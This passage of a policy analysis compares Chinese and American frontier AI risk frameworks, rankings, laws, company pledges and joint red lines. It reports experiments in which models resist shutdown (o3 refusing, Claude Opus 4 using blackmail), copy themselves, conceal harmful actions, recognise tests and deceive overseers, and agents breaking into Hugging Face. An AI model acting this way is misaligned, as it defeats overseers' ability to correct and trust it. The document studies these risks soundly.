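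The political meanings remain in the same document. TC260 counts foreign export controls among the inherent risks, and according to OhmyNews, its principles of trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. OhmyNews concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human beings, while China fears technology escaping the order of the state and society. The second half of that comparison is too narrow. If a Chinese model ran on Chinese chips and gave only approved answers but deceived its testers, TC260 would still list the deception as a flaw in the model.

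Chinese diplomats and state media also use the vocabulary of loss of control for their own purposes. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who, in the same statement, speaks of stopping AI "getting out of control" and keeping it "safe, reliable and controllable", without distinguishing between the two. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the newspaper Global Times argued that excluding China from global AI innovation would increase the risk of loss of control. Global Times thus presents the risk as a reason to oppose American restrictions.

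The leadership may not have settled on one meaning. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but leaders had not made up their minds about it. Practical preparation has also lagged behind the language. In late 2025, AI Safety in China found that TC260's guidance on responding to AI emergencies barely covered frontier risks. A requirement to test whether domestic, politically compliant models resist correction would be better evidence of concern about misalignment than another speech, because the goals of censorship and self-sufficiency would not explain such a requirement.

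### Self-awareness and measurable tasks

TC260 included self-awareness in its scenarios in 2024 and 2025. CAICT, which ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, also names self-awareness as a frontier risk, along with "alignment resistance", according to AI Safety in China. No American company's threshold depends on a model being self-aware. OpenAI's levels are based on the speed and quality of research, and Google DeepMind's are based on what a model could do to its overseers.

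The most likely reason is that the texts serve different purposes. When a model reaches a company threshold, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release, so its staff need a test that can settle whether the model has reached it. OpenAI made measurability a condition for tracking a capability. TC260's scenario imposed no such duty, so TC260 could describe a chain of events that included a step nobody can measure. In version 1.0 it was also writing about ethics, where it is natural to ask whether a machine might become something like a person.

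Loss of control also does not require self-awareness in the stronger sense. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no feelings about its own existence, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. A regulator who waited for signs of consciousness might therefore act too late. A developer who watched only the speed of AI research could overlook a model that contributes little to research but resists correction.

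CAICT tried to measure something like ambition in AI models with the "appeal for power" test that ChinAI mentions. If the test consists of questions about a model's goals, it measures the model's answers, much as a content test does. A model trained to give acceptable answers would deny seeking power, regardless of how it behaved as an agent with access to other systems.

Chinese researchers have since measured behaviour directly. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks they could finish only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem. Another Fudan team found that weaker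 agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones were more likely to conceal what they were doing. These studies test what models can or will do in artificial settings, so the percentages do not predict how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

Version 3.0's entry on unexpected behaviour also describes things an evaluator can observe, such as refusing instructions or hiding an ability. The contrast between the Chinese focus on self-awareness and the Western focus on measurement was therefore sharper in 2024 than it is now. Some of the new concern about self-improvement also arose in China and the West at almost the same time. On 22 September 2026, eight days after TC260 published version 3.0, OpenAI warned that recursive self-improvement could cause people to lose effective control over AI development, and said that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous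 form until it was safe.

In *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, Zhang Jing (2026) put that warning to Ma Xingjun, a Fudan researcher who works on making AI self-improvement safe. Ma thinks that AI is still essentially a tool and that talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated. But he says AI systems can become so complex, and their reports so long, that people have to ask the AI itself what it has done, without knowing whether to believe the answer. Better tests have not yet led to better model behavior. According to a May 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the group's latest monitoring showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control was stagnating.

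## How each side ranks the dangers and what developers must do

A framework can list a danger without requiring anyone to act on it. TC260, for example, now gives loss of control a prominent place but has not set a level at which a developer must stop. Priorities and duties are better evidence than lists of dangers of what officials and companies take seriously. Few of the documents rank the dangers outright. CAICT did so in its November 2025 report and placed loss of control near the bottom.

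### CAICT's order of priority

CAICT proposed deciding which risks to address first by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology involved. *AI Safety in China* describes the four resulting levels, one of which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

| Priority | Risks | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already visible in current systems (CAICT named no examples) | Severe and likely |
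| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the trial stage, or risks with limited reach | Little threat so far |

CAICT added that loss of control still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

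An invented scoring rule that reproduces this order gives some idea of how far loss of control would rise if CAICT thought it more likely. Each variable gets a score from 1 to 3:

*priority = severity × likelihood × maturity*

A chatbot leak scores 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, and loss of control scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. If the likelihood of loss of control rises to 2, its score doubles to 6, and if it rises to 3, the two risks tie at 9. Loss of control ranks above the leak only if the technology also matures. With likelihood at 3 and maturity at 2, it scores 18 out of a possible 27. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them gives the same ranking in each of these cases.

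Likelihood alone might therefore not put loss of control at the top of the ranking, partly because maturity overlaps with likelihood. A technology that barely exists is unlikely to hurt anyone soon, so CAICT in effect marks loss of control down twice for the same reason.

CAICT's ranking also gives surprisingly little weight to severity, since it places a "very high" harm below a "relatively low" one. Calculating expected losses could reverse that order. Suppose 100 chatbot leaks a year cost $1 million each, while loss of control would cost $100 trillion and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected annual loss is $100 million from the leaks and $10 billion from loss of control. Nobody can defend a figure like one in 10,000, and an institute that tests products has some reason to prioritize risks it can observe. But if a danger takes years to prepare for, a ranking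 based on near-term likelihood may move it up too late for developers to be ready.

CAICT's January 2026 report already contained some evidence for a higher likelihood. It cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 84% of the time when it was about to be shut down. Researchers staged these situations, and neither model escaped anyone's control. Still, the experiments show current models resisting correction, whereas CAICT's medium-low rating was for a hypothetical AGI. A milder form of loss of control might deserve a higher rating under CAICT's own scheme.

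In February 2026, CAICT added frontier safety to its benchmark, including self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, AI Safety in China pointed out that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* highlights tests of coding models, development platforms, smartphones, agents and the share of programming that AI does unaided. Companies register for these tests and receive certificates, which may be why CAICT began with products they sell. In its first results of the year, agents that run on a user's own device rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

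State security minister Chen Yixin's list of dangers differs from the others. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* gives his six risks in order: political security, cyberattack, leaks of secrets, technological monopoly, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. He does not list loss of control or help with biological weapons separately. Chen numbered the risks without calling the order a ranking, but as security minister he probably put political security first deliberately.

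### The Framework's grades

TC260 grades uses of AI instead of ranking dangers. Version 3.0 of its framework bases the grade on the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use, and calls for countermeasures to match. The first annex covers the grading principles. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 has five grades and provides for more detailed rules in each industry.

A draft Chinese standard on AI applications shows how such grading could work. According to China Briefing, assessors use a risk's probability and severity to assign one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". The risks fall into five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The strictest applicable level decides the overall grade, so a system rated 5 for the physical world and 1 for everything else would be graded 5.

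The same model might therefore be graded low-risk when it writes advertisements for one shop and close to the highest risk when it sets drug doses in a thousand hospitals. OpenAI's thresholds depend instead on what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. Grading by use is better at identifying the risk of ordinary software used in dangerous settings, but it is less suited to a very capable model that a company uses only for its own AI research. The small scale of use would tend to lower that model's grade, unless assessors based the grade mainly on its level of intelligence.

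Officials have also begun to explain who would check the grades and safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media that the system combines company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, from a technical centre under the CAC, said there was still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data or backdoors in open-source components, or of the strength of safeguards. He did not mention tests of whether a model can help with weapons or resist shutdown.

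The framework is voluntary, so companies need some other reason to follow it. The law professor Wen Yuheng suggested on CCTV News that one reason was reputation, because users would trust a company more if it followed the guidance.

A separate Chinese standard ranks incidents after they happen, sorting them into four tiers by the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation as an example from the top tier. The standard covers content security, data security and cyberattacks. It counts a chatbot sharing hacking techniques as a content incident, though an American evaluator would mainly care about what the chatbot let someone do. California's SB 53 does not list misinformation among the routes to catastrophe, so a false story spread by AI would legally count as a catastrophe only if it led to mass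 casualties or enormous damage through a route the law does list.

### American priorities and statutes

When the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, it said the institute would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This focus is much like the "maturity" criterion in CAICT's scheme, since both institutions test models and give priority to dangers that a tester can show today. But CAISI's examples could kill large numbers of people, while CAICT's example of a medium priority is a leak of customer data. Neither institution puts loss of control among its top concerns.

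The White House's plan, America's AI Action Plan, gives similar dangers little space. It contains more than 90 policy actions, which CAICT says are meant to speed up innovation. The sections on testing frontier models for national security risks and on biosecurity come last, in the third of three parts. Position is weak evidence of importance, but most of the plan is about building and exporting AI faster.

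California's SB 53 does not rank the dangers it covers. It applies the same threshold of harm to help with weapons, a cyberattack by an unsupervised model and a model's escape from control, and counts any of them as catastrophic above it. California law therefore gives loss of control more weight than CAISI's stated priorities do.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Before releasing a new frontier model, such a company must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

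One such violation is failing to follow the company's own published framework. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account, so what companies commit to in them matters.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. CAICT describes the act as drawing safety red lines for the most advanced models. That description better fits the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Hochul agreed to relies on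 disclosure, as California's law does.

Neither state therefore requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a model. The CAC, by contrast, can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market until its provider has completed the security assessment and filing, though the prescribed tests are about content. A model that helped novices make a nerve agent could reach the public in the United States if its developer had published the required documents and followed its own framework, and in China if it refused the questions that the tests require it to refuse.

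### What American companies have promised

Company pledges go further than the statutes, at least on paper. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to release a model that reaches High only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and requires safeguards during development too for a model that reaches Critical. But OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

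CAICT's account of this document is out of date. CAICT says that version 2 uses four grades of risk, allows OpenAI to deploy only models graded medium or below, and lists four dangers, including persuasion and autonomy. Those features come from the December 2023 trial version. A Chinese company that relied on CAICT's report would wrongly think that OpenAI still had a threshold for persuasion.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, sets a lower threshold for serious harm than its Preparedness Framework does. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the governance framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 uses the same figures. The Preparedness Framework's threshold starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so an attack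 that killed 200 people would meet only the lower threshold.

In 2026, Anthropic weakened its central promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3.0 of the company's policy dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Its reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one company may only let a less careful one take the lead, but Anthropic's duty to pause now depends on its rivals' progress.

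In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, but it could add the outside audits that SB 53 lacks.

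### What Chinese companies have promised

The closest Chinese equivalent is the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT. The commitments cover risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research into frontier safety. In July 2025, 18 of the companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, such as how they organise their safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and respond to emergencies.

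That is fewer than three practices per company for six areas of commitment, and describing how a safety team works does not show what its model can do. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 developers had signed by September 2025, are stricter. Signatories promise to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risks below them. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was among the first to sign in 2024, but as of June 2026 it had not published a full safety framework.

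Newer Chinese pledges follow the products. In early February 2026, 13 companies signed commitments on agent safety, as AI Safety in China notes.

Independent tests have found problems in Chinese models, but the results are usually hard to connect to a particular model or company. ChinAI points out that CAICT identified the three developers of the 15 coding models it tested in 2025 but anonymised most of the results. When testers tried to induce harmful content, one unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced it at a rate 200% higher than before. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test, which found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. The institute called this a new kind of content security risk.

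DeepSeek changed the picture in December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. The summary is the clearest example so far of a large Chinese developer tying the release of a model to its capabilities. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three levels:

- **L1:** the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model on comparable benchmarks. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and release its weights.
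- **L2:** the model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but has not reached the global frontier. DeepSeek must analyse it against safety red lines, apply strict safeguards and give explicit approval before release. To publish the weights, it must also test the model without its safeguards and consider releasing it in stages.
- **L3:** the model equals or exceeds the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show, and record internally, an adequate margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

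The test without safeguards is a serious requirement, because it would produce the kind of evidence that a test of refusals cannot.

The levels are relative, however. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 80 on a benchmark where the best open-weight model scores 75 and the best model of any kind scores 90. It belongs at L2. If a rival then releases the weights of a model that scores 85, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis or the test, though it is as dangerous as before.

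There is a reasonable case for this, since releasing a model adds little danger if criminals can already download a better one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could release a model just below the current best without much scrutiny, and the number of capable open models would keep growing. Unless DeepSeek compares models separately for each danger, it could also miss one that is mediocre overall but unusually good at biology.

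OpenAI's exception for a careless competitor and Anthropic's condition about its lead have the same weakness. All three companies make part of their duty depend on what other developers do, and those developers may well be in the other country.

Chinese legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed a more direct way to control powerful open models. They suggest a permanent centre to assess the models, with three tiers based on a model's capability and how widely it could spread. According to AI Safety in China, the highest tier would cover models that pose serious threats if malicious people acquired them. A model would stay in that tier even when a competitor released a better one.

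### What Chinese tests have found

Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the Chinese test results that cover the widest range of dangers. Its July 2025 report sorted recent models from several countries by the yellow and red lines in its joint framework with Concordia AI. No model crossed a red line. In the 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues revised the tests for five of the dangers and examined ways to reduce those dangers.

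| Danger | Result in 2025 | What the 2026 edition added |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model crossed the yellow line | More complex attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical | Could not rule out that most models had crossed it | Not among the five updated areas |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models had crossed it | Models persuading other models |
| Strategic deception | Most had not; some reasoning models had | Experiments on misalignment that emerges unexpectedly |
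| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed it | Agents that go wrong while expanding their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most had not; some reasoning models had | A setting with limited resources |

Most models crossed the warning line for persuasion, the danger that official Chinese texts are least likely to treat as a capability. The laboratory set that line itself, so the result partly reflects its choice. A yellow result for persuasion also does not mean the same amount of harm as one for biology, so readers cannot use the colours to rank the dangers.

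In the 2026 tests, the researchers turned more of their attention to what a model might do by itself or to another model. Four of the five areas concern this at least in part, and the team also monitored the agent OpenClaw while it interacted with other agents on a social platform called Moltbook. The updated areas did not include biological and chemical risks, about which the 2025 report was least reassuring. CAISI's stated priorities are almost the opposite.

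Concordia AI, the laboratory's partner on the framework, compares models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it launched in late 2025. The platform covers cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It tests both what a model can do and how safely it behaves, then combines the results in a risk index. If two models are equally good at hacking, the one that refuses fewer malicious requests has the higher index. A model's index can stay level as its abilities grow if its safeguards improve enough to compensate.

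This approach combines the capability tests that American developers emphasise with the refusal tests that Chinese regulators require. It also helps explain why Concordia AI found progress on misuse but not on loss of control. Developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for malware, but training one to be honest with its overseers is harder, and no regulator in either country checks for it. However, any index that credits refusals may understate the danger of open-weight models, because users can remove their refusals.

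Two official outlets, the *People's Daily* and a newspaper of the Xinhua News Agency, have covered the platform, according to AI Safety in China. This coverage suggests that the subject is acceptable in China, but it does not oblige any developer to improve its score.

### Compliance and its limits

The Asia Society reported after the 2026 World AI Conference that Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance. They have good reason to, because the filing rules focus on content. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped shape China's rules on generative AI, said in an interview that regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". According to ChinAI, she also said that the rules do not require companies to regularly attack their own models to find weaknesses.

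Her account also helps identify the exceptions, because if no rule requires such tests, a company that runs them must have another motive. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability, and DeepSeek now has a policy under which it might never release the weights of its best model. Filing with the CAC required neither step. Both companies may have had commercial motives, since foreign customers may want reassurance and a company that keeps its weights can charge for access. "Systemic risk" is also the term used in the EU's AI Act, so DeepSeek may have been trying to comply with European rules.

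The Asia Society's description therefore still fits most of what Chinese companies publish, but fits DeepSeek less well than it did in July. A better test will come when DeepSeek builds a model at L3 and has to decide whether to release it.

Some Chinese scholars want the state to decide when to halt high-risk AI systems. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has called for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to AI Safety in China, he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers have no consensus on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives an American official a comparable power.

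## Statements signed by both sides

Americans and Chinese have also signed some of the same texts about AI. A joint text is a stricter test of agreement than two national documents, because either side can remove what it will not accept. Both sides therefore accepted the wording of any danger that appears, but a danger may be missing because they disagreed about it or because they did not think it worth negotiating over.

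### What the governments have agreed

The Bletchley Declaration is the broadest official text. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it at a British summit on 1 November 2023. They warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said frontier AI could also amplify risks such as disinformation.

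The declaration covers all four dangers in some form, but its wording is loose. "Biotechnology" leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Disinformation" describes false content, which is closer to the Chinese regulators' definition of danger than to OpenAI's old persuasion category. The declaration sets no thresholds and creates no duties.

China did not sign the more specific statement issued at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. In it, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU described two severe risks in some detail: models that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating themselves without permission. China's absence may have had nothing to do with those passages, since China's TC260 used similar language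 about weapons four months later. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States refused to sign.

Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the frontier safety frameworks, this understanding concerns weapons that the two governments already have. It also differs from most accounts of loss of control, because a government could give the decision to an AI that had never escaped or resisted anyone.

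### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the Biden administration's proposals a "cold shoulder", then decided that discussing AI safety had little downside. The Trump administration dismissed the subject until Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos. By the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought Washington was the side pushing to discuss AI safety.

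Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session of the new dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade talks, held in the United States in September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who are economic officials rather than AI regulators, chaired the session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

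Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). The two governments then published separate accounts of what the leaders had agreed. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

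The American account was similar in substance but used a different name for the talks. China's foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese name suggests that Beijing did not think this required it to change its own terminology.

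The word "incident" is vaguer and may cause more trouble. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it did not order the attack.

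The two countries' domestic rules could lead their officials to disagree about when to use the channel. Suppose AI agents spread a fake video that causes panic in a Chinese city. China's incident standard can put large-scale AI misinformation in its top tier, so officials in Beijing might well call. An American official who used California's SB 53 definition of an incident might not see why they were calling.

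In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the next round. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sheehan had favoured technical talks about testing in May, but pointed out that learning how to test for a dangerous capability can indirectly help a country build it. He thought the two sides could still share fairly high-level information.

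Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

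That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, but there is little evidence for it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Washington has also not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

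The officials held their own session later, which United Daily News reported the two sides had set for 27 November. It remains unclear what, if anything, they agreed there. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which none of the official understandings so far covers.

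### A company pledge without a list

Companies from both countries agreed on a procedure in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024. Z.ai was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

The commitments require signatories to set thresholds for "severe risks" but do not list those risks. A company could satisfy the wording by setting thresholds for cyberattack and biological weapons but none for persuasion or loss of control. Z.ai's signature therefore shows that it accepted the idea of a capability threshold, but not which capabilities it was worried about.

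### The scientists' red lines

Scientists have been much more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
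- **Power seeking:** no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no AI system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
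- **Deception:** no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other four lines.

Three of the five lines concern a system acting against or without its overseers, so the list covers loss of control more than misuse. Much as under SB 53, the line on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a system carries out by itself, so a criminal who used a model as an assistant would not cross it.

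Most of the lines are strict because they concern what a system is *able* to do. A model that could copy itself would cross the first line even if it never did so. Two open-weight models copied themselves in Fudan University's trials, but it is debatable whether they crossed the line, because the researchers had told them to do it, which arguably counts as human approval. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's agents crossed the line on cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the scientists never specified how large a loss counts as "serious".

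In the Shanghai statement of July 2025, participants called for red lines that account for both a system's capability to do something and its propensity to do it. They concentrated on alignment and human control, and warned that some systems already showed an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. A statement from London in April 2026 addressed misuse in cyberattacks and biology.

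Two other expert texts cover similar ground under different sponsors. The World Internet Conference's November 2025 report proposes restrictions on CBRN and missile misuse. A May 2026 meeting sponsored by Singapore's government led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The Singapore report ranks research needs, so it does not commit anyone to a limit. On biological and chemical weapons, the contributors want uplift studies paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also want ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that users cannot easily restore it. On cyberattack, they want harder tests and faster repair of flaws in critical infrastructure. On loss of control, they want evaluations that still work when a model recognises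 that it is being tested, because they think this is already a major problem for safety testing.

Casper and Mindermann also include a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles for managing their risks. The principles include giving an agent only the permissions it needs, making its identity traceable and being able to interrupt it. TC260's September annex on agents uses similar measures for permissions and identity.

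### The dangers that recur

| Date | Text or understanding | Who agreed | Main dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; problems of control |
| Mar 2024 | Beijing red lines | Scientists | Weapons of mass destruction; autonomous cyberattack; self-replication and self-improvement; power seeking; deception of overseers |
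| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies | "Severe risks", not listed |
| Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi understanding | Two presidents | AI control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | Shanghai statement | Scientists | Loss of control, including deception |
| Nov 2025 | World Internet Conference report | About 40 experts | Misuse in CBRN and missile domains |
| Apr 2026 | London statement | Scientists | Cyber and biological misuse |
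| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus | Over 100 contributors | Cyberattack; biological and chemical weapons; loss of control |
| Sept 2026 | Incident channel and dialogue | Two governments, in separate statements | "AI incidents", undefined |
| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen understanding | Two presidents, by Bessent's account | Military decisions without human involvement |

Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear repeatedly in the joint statements, and biological weapons are the type of weapon included most consistently. Persuasion is largely absent. The Bletchley Declaration mentions disinformation, but the Beijing red line on deception covers deceiving designers and regulators, not voters or lonely users. The Singapore Consensus comes closer to addressing lonely users when it discusses sycophancy, a model's habit of affirming a person's harmful beliefs, but it treats sycophancy as a mental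 health and consumer protection issue.

A joint limit on persuasion may be hard to agree on partly because the two sides would have to define illegitimate influence. American evaluators count it as a fault when a model repeats Chinese Communist Party narratives, while Chinese rules require services to uphold "mainstream" values. A ban on helping terrorists make a pathogen would not require a shared definition of illegitimate influence.

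The repetition is also weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests, because the same people appear in several rows. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin all signed the Beijing red lines and sat on the Singapore report's steering committee. Saad Siddiqui, who led the 2024 comparison of Chinese and American documents, also contributed to the Singapore report.

### Whether the signatories speak for anyone else

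These texts may reveal little about either country's priorities. Scientists who travel to a meeting on AI safety are already worried about it, and the Singapore contributors took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Diplomats do represent their governments, but they can sign a statement because their government gives up nothing by doing so. Gewirtz's account of Beijing's change of mind fits that description. So does Trump's conduct in September, when he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

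Some of the Chinese scientists involved in these statements also work on domestic rules, so concerns they express abroad could reach Chinese guidance. Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Laboratory, was on the Singapore steering committee, and Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Zhou leads a recently created Chinese working group on technical standards for AI safety. Liu Bo and Hu Naying of CAICT also contributed to the Singapore report.

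An institution does not necessarily share the priorities of a meeting its staff attend. CAICT rated loss of control medium-low six months before two of its employees joined a meeting that made loss of control a research priority. The institute may have been changing its mind, since it added loss of control to its benchmark between the rating and the meeting. Or the two employees may have been more worried than their institute was.

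Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, which write their own frontier safety frameworks, contributed to the Singapore report. So did officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. The list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI or NIST, which are part of the US federal government.

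## Explanations offered for the differences

Most explanations for the differences point to a lasting trait of one country, such as China's system of censorship or the influence of American technology companies. Such traits may explain why the two countries' lists started out different, but they cannot by themselves explain why the lists then changed so much in a short time. Between 2024 and 2026, TC260 added open-weight models, agents, models that deceive their testers and a principle on loss of control to its framework. After January 2025, the Trump administration revoked Biden's definition of a dangerous model and told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk management framework, but it kept weapons and cyberattack among its concerns.

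### Rules inherited from internet control

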